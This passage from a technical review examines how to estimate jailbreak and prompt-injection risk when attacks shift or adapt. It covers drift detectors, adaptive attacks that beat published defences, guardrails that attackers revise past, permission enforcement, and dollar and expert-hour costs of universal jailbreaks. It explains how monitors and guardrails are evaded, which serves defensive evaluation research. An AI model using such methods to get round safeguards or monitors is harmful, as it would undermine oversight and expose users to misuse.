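3. It takes the smallest of these averages, which is the evidence against the known method that fits best.
4. It raises an alarm if this minimum stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Taking the minimum across known methods matters because the detector should react only if no known method fits. A cipher will look very unusual compared with role-play attacks even when ciphers are already in the calibration set. In the main experiment the threshold was 2.556, so the detector reacted only if the geometric mean of the p-values was below about 8% for every known method.

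Requiring three threshold crossings in a row before raising an alarm removes many brief false alarms, so the threshold can be lower. In a separate test on shorter streams, this rule detected 46.7% of unseen methods, compared with 20.7% when the alarm was raised at the first crossing.

Qian and colleagues tested the detector on 11 attack methods and four models. In each of 330 configurations, they left one method out of training and calibration. The unseen method started at prompt 501 of each 1,000-prompt stream. Persist-3 detected it in 45.8% of streams, and a cumulative detector, which adds up evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither gave a false alarm in 1,835 streams that each used a single known method, and each gave false alarms in less than 1% of streams that switched between known methods.

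The false-alarm results are very good, but Persist-3 missed the new method in more than half of the streams, even after 500 prompts. The cumulative detector does better because it can accumulate weak evidence over hundreds of prompts. When the researchers limited it to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%. But its long memory also makes it harder to choose a threshold. In the separate experiment with a fixed threshold, its false-alarm rate rose to 14.8% over 1,000 prompts, compared with 1.0% for Persist-3.

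Some methods were much easier to detect than others. For each of the 11 methods, Qian and colleagues calculated a margin, the average evidence against the nearest known method minus the threshold. The correlation between this margin and the detection rate was 0.98. Much of this correlation is expected, since both figures come from the same kind of p-values on the same pool of test prompts. Still, it confirms that the detector misses new methods that resemble a known one inside the model. Missing such a method matters less if it succeeds about as often as the one it resembles, but the study doesn't test whether it does.

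The paper also proves a lower bound on the chance of detection:

chance of detection ≥ 1 − L × K × exp(−2WΔ² / b²).

Here L is the number of crossings required, K is the number of known methods, W is the length of the window and Δ is the margin. The remaining term, b = ln(n + 1), is the most evidence a single prompt can provide when each method has n calibration prompts. With 100 calibration prompts per method, ten known methods, three crossings and a margin of 1, a 95% guarantee requires

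W ≥ (4.615² / 2) × ln(30 / 0.05) ≈ 68.1,

so the window must hold 69 prompts. The experiments use ten, for which the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

In this example, the bound can't guarantee a 95% chance of detection with a window of ten, however unusual the attack is. The evidence can't exceed 4.615, so with a threshold of 2.556 the margin can't exceed 2.06, and at that margin the bound guarantees only a 44% chance of detection. The bound is conservative, so the true chance may be much higher, but support for using Persist-3 with short windows has to come from the experiments.

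### What the alarm adds to a guardrail

Qian and colleagues also tested whether alarms could help block attacks. They replayed stored attack streams through two existing defences, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, and sent every prompt after an alarm to a stricter review. They assumed this review would always stop a harmful answer. The table shows the share of otherwise successful attacks that each system blocked.

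| Defence | Alone | With Persist-3 | With the cumulative detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points came from reviewing an extra 8% to 16% of prompts in the streams with an unseen method.

But reviewing prompts at random might have worked about as well. Prompt Guard let through 1,228 of the 1,729 successful attacks in these streams of 29,200 prompts. If it let through about 69% of all prompts, as it did in streams of known methods, about 6% of those were successful attacks. Among the extra prompts sent for review, 5.3% were successful attacks with Persist-3 and 5.8% with the cumulative detector. This rough comparison suggests that much of the gain came from reviewing more prompts rather than from choosing the right ones. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an extra trigger can never lower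 the block rate, and that they haven't compared theirs with other triggers under the same limits on false alarms.

All the streams contained only attacks. In public use, a filter would first have to separate attacks from ordinary prompts, and a new method that the filter missed would never reach Persist-3. The results also do not show how often ordinary users would set off the alarm.

Mixed attack traffic could cause false alarms too. If the last ten prompts come from several known methods, they may not all fit any one of them. Persist-3 raised an alarm in 2.7% of streams that switched between known methods every 40 prompts and in 61% of those that switched every five. Attacks from many people arrive interleaved, so the traffic reaching a single monitor for a whole service would be closer to the second case. A separate monitor for each user would help, but most of these monitors would receive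 very few attacks.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

The studies by Leong and by Qian and colleagues create a shift at a chosen moment. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks changes between February and December 2023, with a dataset of 19,650 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations and about 3,900 jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks in the dataset are partly simulated. The researchers built 3,000 of them from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they sampled templates by how many votes each had or how quickly it was gaining them, then added harmful requests. Another 900 jailbreaks came from online forums and similar sites. The dataset therefore shows which human-written jailbreaks were popular at each time, but not how often people used them against a particular service.

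Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week on its own predictions, without new human labels. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the fixed one. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

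This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could still recognise most of each week's new ones. It worked less well when the researchers started with one week of labelled data instead of a month. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the self-trained detector then missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for one that kept receiving correct labels.

Sudden changes were a much bigger problem. The retrained detector caught only 14% of successful attacks that used optimised suffixes and 10% of those from AutoDAN, both automated methods that weren't in the dataset. Self-training could make this worse, since any attack the detector misses enters the next round of training labelled "harmless".

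For such cases, Piet and colleagues propose active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the new answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak. This method caught 79% of successful suffix attacks and 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

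A 1% false-positive rate is too high for automatic blocking, since a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would get 10,000 false flags. The researchers suggest using active monitoring to bring possible new attacks to human analysts. This method tests whether the jailbreak works, so it comes closer to measuring risk than monitors that look only at prompts. But it starts only after the model has given a harmful answer and another classifier has recognised it as harmful. The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector, and the jailbreaks in the study are from 2023.

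### What an alarm permits

If an alarm is genuine, the old and new traffic are no longer exchangeable, and the developer should stop applying the old failure rate to current attacks. The alarm doesn't provide a new rate. A 2% estimate could now be far too low, or too high if the new method never works.

The size of the test statistic, D, doesn't settle this either. If D is 0.3, the total variation distance between the old and new scores is at least 0.3, apart from sampling error. But the guarantees that allow for a limited shift require an upper bound on the distance. The prompts could have changed much more than the scores did, and D doesn't measure how the change affected the chance of a harmful answer.

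The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the old estimate still holds. In the earlier example of a system that failed on 2% of known attacks, a new family that succeeded 40% of the time would double the overall risk if it made up about 5% of attempts. But in Leong's simulation, the KS monitor needed a share of 20% for reliable detection.

An alarm is therefore most useful for deciding when to collect new labels. The developer shouldn't label only the prompts that set it off, because those were selected for being unusual and may not represent later ones. A theorem by Qian and colleagues about adding a newly detected method to the calibration set similarly requires a labelled sample collected after the alarm. They haven't tested this step in practice.

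## When the attacker adapts to the defence

A sample of attacks collected after an alarm shows what attackers were doing before the developer responded. If the developer then tightens a guardrail, some attackers will notice that their prompts have stopped working and try others. The estimates so far have mostly assumed that new attacks come from a fixed, though perhaps unfamiliar, distribution. Adaptive attackers change that distribution in response to each change in the defence.

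### How a threshold changes the attacks it faces

Suppose a guardrail scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. In the calibration set, 4% of attacks score below 0.5 and get a harmful answer, so the developer estimates a failure rate of 4%. An attacker who can see which prompts get blocked rewrites each one until it scores below 0.5. If 40% of the rewritten prompts still get a harmful answer, the true failure rate is 40%. If the developer lowered the threshold to 0.3 and recalibrated on the old attacks, the estimated failure rate would again be low, but the attacker would rewrite the prompts to score below 0.3.

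The attacker selected the new attacks to score below a threshold that the developer computed from the old ones, so the old and new attacks are not exchangeable. A larger calibration set wouldn't fix this, because it would only reduce sampling error.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, give a notation for this. If λ is the strictness of the threshold, D(λ) is the distribution of cases that arrive while that threshold is in force, and the risk is

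R(λ) = average loss at threshold λ, over cases drawn from D(λ).

A developer who calibrates a new threshold on old attacks measures the threshold's loss on D(λ_old). In the paper's main example, a bank's credit rules change how people spend, which changes the data the bank uses to predict defaults.

They prove that a developer can still control the risk if D(λ) changes smoothly with λ. The developer starts with a threshold so strict that no failure is possible, for instance one that blocks everything, and collects data. They then relax the threshold only as far as

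measured loss + allowance for sampling error + τ × (size of the step) ≤ target risk,

where τ is larger than the fastest rate at which the distribution of losses can change as the threshold moves. They collect new data at the new threshold and repeat until the steps become too small to matter.

For jailbreaks, τ could be very large. For example, if a role-play template's prompts all score 0.60 and the developer relaxes the threshold from 0.59 to 0.61, everyone who had been sending blocked ciphers may switch to the template. If half of its prompts get harmful answers, the failure rate jumps by 50 percentage points over a step of 0.02, so τ has to be more than 25. With a target risk of 5%, each step can then be at most 0.05/25 = 0.002, and crossing the whole range of scores takes at least 500 rounds of newly labelled attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate is usually unknown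 and suggest using knowledge of the field to choose τ. The proof also assumes that the same threshold always attracts the same attacks, which stops being true when someone invents a new template.

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles people who change their inputs in response to a model. Its coverage guarantee assumes that the range of responses the developer allows for roughly covers the real one. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need this assumption, but it limits only the long-run error rate of its predictions and can adjust only after the true labels arrive.

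### Average risk and best-choice risk

Suppose a developer tests 20 attack methods. Nineteen each succeed on 1% of requests, and one succeeds on 60%. The average is (19 × 1% + 60%) / 20 = 3.95%, which is the success rate for an attacker who picks a method at random and tries it once. An attacker who can try all 20 on each request succeeds on at least 60% of requests. The rate is 67% if the methods succeed independently, and it could be as high as 79% if no two methods work on the same request.

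The attacker doesn't have to know which method is strong. Someone who tries ten methods at random on one request has an even chance of trying the strong one and, if attempts succeed or fail independently, succeeds about 37% of the time. They can then start with the strong method on the next request. If they also post it online and its share of all attempts grows from a twentieth to half, the overall success rate per attempt rises from 3.95% to 30.5% without anyone inventing a new method.

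It helps to separate three quantities. Let s(a, x) be the chance that attack a succeeds on request x. Then

average risk = mean over all a and x of s(a, x),

risk from the best single attack = largest value, over all a, of the mean over x of s(a, x),

risk from the best attack on each request = mean over x of the largest s(a, x).

Each figure is at least as large as the one above it. For the letter-code variants that Maple and colleagues tested, the three figures were about 16%, 81% and 100%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper about attacks on image classifiers, recommended reporting results for the best attack on each input.

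Best-choice risk depends heavily on which methods the developer tests. If the developer in the example had left out the strong method, the average would have been 1% instead of 3.95%, but the figure for an attacker who tries every method would have been about 17% instead of 67%. Adding methods to a test can only raise this figure, so any finite test gives a lower bound on it, apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge.

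### When the dependence is known

Statisticians have worked out how to restore coverage when new cases depend on old ones, provided they know the form of the dependence. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) considered an engineer who measures some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses the model to propose a better protein. The proposal is not an independent draw, because it depends on the earlier measurements. But how well a given protein works does not depend on how it was chosen. They call this feedback covariate shift, in which the data determine which input comes next but the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same.

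An attacker who learns from refusals fits this definition fairly well if the input is the full prompt, since what they have learned affects only which prompt they send. (If the developer patches the model, the chance of a harmful answer changes too, and the definition no longer applies.)

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the idea to many rounds of feedback. As in ordinary weighted conformal prediction, imagine a bag of n + 1 cases without knowing which came last. If f is the probability density of seeing the cases in a particular order, then

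chance that case i came last = (sum of f over all orders ending in case i) / (sum of f over all orders).

These chances become the weights. When the data are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so each case gets a weight of 1/(n + 1). When an algorithm chose the later cases, the orders it was more likely to produce count for more. Prinster and colleagues prove that the resulting prediction sets have the target coverage for any joint distribution with a density.

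One obstacle they name to using this result is computation, since even ten cases have about 3.6 million possible orders. They get around this by considering only the last few rounds of feedback. In simulated protein design, versions that used the last three or four rounds kept coverage at or above the target for all ten rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round version fell below it. The intervals were occasionally infinitely wide.

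The other obstacle is that f is usually unknown. In the protein experiments, the researchers knew f where they needed it because they had written the rule that chose each protein. The rule picked a protein with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted quality), where λ sets how strongly the rule favours proteins with higher predicted quality.

Nobody can look up the rule that attackers follow. Suppose they did use one of this form to choose between plain requests, which succeed 1% of the time, and role-play, which succeeds 20% of the time:

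| λ | Share of attempts using role-play | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 87% | 17.5% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 19.9% |

A developer who knew λ could compute the weights and get the right risk estimate. But attackers don't disclose their λ, it would differ between attackers, and real people may not follow any rule this simple. Attackers can also invent new kinds of prompt, which breaks the overlap condition. The method could work for an automated red team whose choices the developer controls, but the guarantee would then cover only that red team.

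### A guarantee that failed on chosen questions

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, September 2026) tests whether a conformal guarantee holds when an attacker acts after calibration, though it uses multiple-choice questions rather than jailbreaks. Hu and Su set a threshold for 90% coverage using models that answered alone. They then showed each model a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 74% across four small models.

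Coverage fell much further on some questions. Hu and Su combined the four models into a single predictor and looked at the tenth of questions where its confidence in the right answer was just high enough for the prediction set to include it. Coverage on these questions fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, 42.6 points below the target. Average coverage over all questions was still 75.7%.

An attacker needs the answer key to find exactly those questions, but can do almost as much damage without it. When the attack targeted the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence, coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Coverage over all questions fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so a developer who monitored the average might not have noticed.

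Reweighting doesn't help, because the questions are the same before and after the attack, so every likelihood ratio is 1. Counting the fabricated conversation as part of the input would make the change a covariate shift, but the attacker can rewrite that conversation after seeing any estimate the developer makes, so, as Hu and Su argue, there is no fixed distribution to compare with the old one. The same choice arises for jailbreaks. If the input is only the harmful request, the jailbreak changes the chance of failure for that input, and if the input is the whole prompt, the attacker controls its distribution.

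Recalibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored average coverage to 90.0% and raised coverage on the targeted tenth to 83.9%. However, the prediction sets grew from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. Some systems act on their own only when a single answer remains and otherwise ask a person. With the recalibrated threshold, such a system would have acted alone on 3.6% of the questions under pressure, compared with 44.6% in normal use. Recalibration also requires the developer to know what kind of pressure to calibrate for.

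### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), the best-known test of adaptive attacks on language models, covers 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used automated methods that revise an attack based on the defended system's responses. For the defences tested on tool-using agents, they also ran a contest with over 500 human participants. Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection and only two to stop jailbreaks. The table shows the highest success rate the automated attacks reached, as a share of the benchmark cases tested.

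| Defence | Threat | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
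| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, is the clearest example of this contrast. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email, had a reported success rate of 2% against it, and the adaptive search raised that rate to 96%.

Some of that rise may come from the extra attempts an attacker gets by searching, rather than from adaptation. When Nasr and colleagues attacked defences with reinforcement learning, as they did for both jailbreak defences, the attacker had 32 sessions of five tries on each case. With a 2% chance of success per try, even an attacker who learned nothing would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 160 independent tries. But repeated tries with a fixed attack are far from independent, because the attack tends to fail on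 the same cases each time, so learning probably explains much of the rise. A control with the same number of tries but no feedback would show how much.

Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker had no information about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew its design.

An optimised attack can exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the model's weaknesses, which would make a defence look worse than it is. Nasr and colleagues saw their attacker exploit the judge during training and checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out false successes.

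The direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from only two defences, both published in 2024, so it is narrower than the headline claim. AttentionSwitch, a newer defence, did much better than those two when Obidov and colleagues attacked it directly, failing to reject only about 15% of attacks. But Nasr and colleagues object to this kind of test, in which researchers run a general-purpose attack without redesigning it for the defence. AttentionSwitch may therefore have done better because it is stronger or because its attacker was weaker.

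### A guardrail that slowed the attacker down

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected prompt injections from real websites and tested them on seven AI agents that browse the web. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. When other models could revise each injection up to 64 times using feedback from the agent, the success rate ranged from 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 95.4% against Kimi K2.

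The success rates of the original injections were a poor guide to which agents would resist the revised ones. The rate rose from 0.6% to 95.4% against Kimi K2 and from 0.6% to 78.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5, which resisted the revised injections best, started at 2.1%.

Chen and colleagues then placed their own guardrail, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated the attacks. It blocked 94.5% of the pages that contained the original injections.

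| Success rate, as a share of tasks | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |

With the guardrail in place, the attacker's success rate within 64 attempts was 84.2%, because the attacker kept revising until a page got through. The guardrail had let the page pass in 848 of the 862 successful attacks. The success rate would have been about 5% if the attacker had been unable to revise the attacks and the guardrail had also blocked 94.5% of those that succeeded without it.

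These results also help separate the effect of revising an attack from the effect of repeating it. The original injection succeeded on 4.0% of tries, so repeating it eight times could succeed on at most about 28% of tasks, while revising it succeeded on 78.9%.

The guardrail did raise the average number of attempts per task, from 9.7 to 17.0, counting failures as 64. This would help most where attackers get few tries, for example because the service suspends their accounts. It would help less against someone who can practise on their own copy of the agent. The attacker in this study in effect did so, because the researchers reset the environment after every attempt. The guardrail also flagged 6.9% of harmless pages, and the agent completed 91.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.9%.

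### Permissions enforced outside the model

Some defences against prompt injection check each action the model tries to take against a list of permissions, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. If the rules forbid sending money to a new account, the software blocks the transfer however persuasive the injected text is. The attacker then has to reach their goal through permitted actions or get the permissions changed.

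*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one such defence, Progent, in June. In Progent, a language model writes the permissions and can update them during a task, while ordinary software enforces them. The researchers wrote an adaptive attack on the model that updates the permissions and ran it on AgentDojo with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent carried out the injected goal, averaged over three runs.

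| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one on average, a very different result from those for the 12 earlier defences. Progent's developers had found similarly low rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, with their own adaptive attacks and a stronger model. There is good reason to expect this kind of defence to resist adaptive attacks better, because rewording an injection can't get a forbidden action past a fixed rule.

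However, the adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate is partly due to the attack being weak. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the standard attack, so the best adaptive attack can't do worse than the standard one. Using the better of the two attacks in each application would have succeeded in about 4.8% of cases. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the injected action as harmless also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They didn't run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, which would have tested this. If it had succeeded in, say, 10% of cases there, compared with 25.8% for the standard attack, most of its poor performance would not have been due to Progent.

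They acknowledge the other limits. They tested only one hand-written attack on a weak agent, and the email and calendar tasks don't show whether the defence works because the agent ignored the injections in those tasks even without the defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

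Other tests of similar defences gave conflicting results. *AgentSys* (2026), which isolates untrusted text from the main agent, reports that the attack success rate rose from 0.78% under the standard attack to 2.06% under an automated adaptive one, compared with 30.66% without a defence. *INFUSE* (2026) tested versions of Progent and another permission system, CaMeL, on five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the confidence interval for the success rate overlapped the one for the undefended agent. *INFUSE* had adapted both systems to its own setting and cautions that the result may not apply to other versions. Evidently, an enforcement layer can work reliably and still let an attack through because its permissions allow it.

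Permissions seem to be a promising defence against harmful actions, but apparently nobody has yet attacked them as hard as the 12 earlier defences. They offer little protection against ordinary jailbreaks, where the harm is in the text of the answer, which the model needs no special permission to write.

### Was the attack strong enough?

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is bad, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. Researchers who study image classifiers faced this problem years earlier. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) identified six ways an attack's optimisation can go wrong and proposed measurements that detect them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advised testing any new attack on defences that are insecure by design. It also suggested removing the protective parts of a defended model and attacking what is left. If the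 attack still fails, something other than the defence is probably stopping it.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) turned this advice into a more specific test. The evaluator modifies the defence so that it has a known weakness and runs the same attack on it. If the attack doesn't find the weakness, its failure against the original defence is little evidence that the defence is robust. For jailbreaks, a developer could train a copy of the model to answer harmful requests when they appear in some unusual format, and check whether the red team finds that format. But a planted weakness may be easier to find than a real one, so a red team that passes this test could still miss real weaknesses.

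Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats attacks that ignore the defence as a baseline and argues for attacks optimised with the defence in place. Ideally, they are optimised against the exact defence that users will face. *AutoDojo* (2026) optimised its attacks on Progent and a similar system using a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test. It notes that its success rates are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against the real configuration.

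Evaluators should also check whether the success rate was still rising when the attempts ran out. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, the rate rose from 69.6% of tasks after 16 attempts to 84.2% after 64, so a test that stopped at 16 would have substantially understated it. Even if the curve flattens, a different kind of attacker may do better. In a subset of the cases that Nasr and colleagues tested, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time.

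That comparison gives a rough idea of how much a failed attack should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a skilled attacker could break a new defence, which seems reasonable given what happened to the previous 12. If the automated search finds 69% of breakable defences and never breaks a sound one, a failed search lowers the odds from 9 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, and the probability only to 74%. A red team that finds 95% of breakable defences would lower it to 31%. (The 69% comes from cases that the researchers selected, so it could be quite different for another defence.)

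Under Kaur's rule, a whole adaptive campaign counts as a single trial, so running the same search for longer does not add another trial. Several teams that share tools and ideas may also miss the same weakness, which makes their failures weaker evidence than failures by the same number of independent teams.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test of this kind can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is robust. If the best attack found succeeds on 15% of requests, the risk from an attacker with the same access and resources is at least about 15%. The test gives no upper limit for attackers who are more skilled or have more time. An upper limit has to come from something that restricts what any attacker can do. A permission check can set one for an agent's actions, but not for the text of a chat model's answers.

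## Reporting estimates that can expire and be revised

When a red team spends a week on a system without breaking it, the developer learns that a week of that team's work wasn't enough. Some evaluators now report how much money, how many expert hours or how many attempts an attacker needs. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots the model's success against the attacker's budget. When the attacker has n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving harmful help on all of them. Measures of effort describe a determined attacker better than an average success rate does, but they can go out of date as soon as someone publishes a new method.

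### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, puts a price on a universal jailbreak for each model, meaning one that works on more than 75% of requests in an area. Timm and colleagues first tried each of the 1,500 combinations of techniques on eight requests, because testing every combination on all 72 requests per area would have cost too much. Combinations that worked on at least half of the eight were then tried on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72.

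Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one this way for either model would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

That last figure depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of combinations are, so an attacker would need to try at least 330 or so on average. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many and still found none, the figure would have risen to about $140,000 without any change in the models. The figure also applies only to random search with FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which they expect to work better against the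 strongest models.

The average price isn't quite what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak. The researchers therefore made a second estimate:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before a success × attempts per combination.

The imagined attacker screens each combination on eight requests, retests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The estimate also corrects for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas. The table shows the results.

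| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

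Grok's weakest area depends on which of the two measures is used. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average price of $24 for cyber, the lowest of any area, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four areas where Grok failed. The price also depends on the attacker's method. An attacker who skips the screening step would pay $719 to $954 for Grok instead of $102 to $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

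The biology column needs particular caution because the automated judges missed many harmful answers. An answer counted as harmful only if all three judges agreed, and in a check against 600 human labels they missed 23.6% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. At those error rates, a combination would have to work about 98% of the time to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the judges missed 20 of 60 harmful answers, and at that rate even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. Their errors can't always be this common, since expert-built combinations passed the biology threshold on the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, some of the "over $14,200" results in that column may reflect missed jailbreaks.

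### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, often measures effort by how long its experts need. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two tests of safeguards against biological misuse on leading systems released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

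The time also varies within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team, which Davies leads, took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

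One successful campaign gives a very imprecise estimate of how long it typically takes to find a jailbreak. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour of work, a single success after seven hours gives a 95% interval of 1.9 to 276 hours for the average time. Under the same assumption, a fortyfold difference between two tests would arise by chance only about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

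By December 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is therefore a more informative measure than whether one exists.

### Whether a price outlasts a percentage

The price of the cheapest known jailbreak has one clear advantage over an average attack success rate: it doesn't depend on how often attackers use each known method. If role-play grows from a tenth of attempts to half, the average success rate may triple, but the cheapest known jailbreak costs the same as before.

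A new method, however, can greatly reduce the time attackers need once it is published. Suppose 100 attackers each need seven hours to find their own jailbreak, or 700 hours in total. If the first one publishes the method and each of the others can apply it in 10 minutes, the total falls to 23.5 hours, or about 14 minutes each. The institute's 10-minute result may be an example, since its expert used a weakness that someone else had already made public. A seven-hour result could become a 10-minute result in the same way, with no change to the model.

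Knowing which existing techniques work can save attackers effort. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert needed about 1.3 combinations of techniques on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, compared with about 16 for random search. Much of that advantage came from knowing which techniques to include and which to leave out, and a list of good techniques takes almost no effort to copy.

Estimates of the time an attacker needs probably hold up less well against a new method than estimates of the failure rate. In the worked example below, a method that makes up 5% of attempts raises the failure rate from 1% to about 3% while it works. The same method could cut the attacker's time by 98%, from seven hours to 10 minutes. But the failure rate looks stable partly because it gives little weight to the few attackers who use the new method, and they may be the most dangerous. A developer who reports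 both can use the failure rate to describe the typical attempt and the time estimate to describe the determined attacker.

If the system and the cost of using the model stay the same, the lowest known price can only fall as attackers learn. A price is therefore useful only with a date, a system version and a description of the attacker. The version matters because an update can make the system harder to jailbreak in one area and not in others. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology among expert-built combinations on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they found about as many or more on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

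### Fixed tests and later attackers

Knowing how often systems pass automated tests and then fail against people would help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may be an example. It was still OpenAI's latest public model at the end of June 2026, so it was probably the chatbot that the institute's red team had broken in about six hours that spring. When FAR.AI tried its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5, none worked as a universal jailbreak in cyber or any other area. The two tests used different requests and standards of success, and OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between. Even so, FAR.AI's result alone would have given a developer little warning of the red team's success.

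Anthropic's models show a similar contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers, a real-time monitoring system, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences like this, and none of their combinations was universal against Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. But *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on the same two models, and some attacks got through. Most of the successful attacks were adaptive, while fixed attempts to disguise a request almost never worked. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

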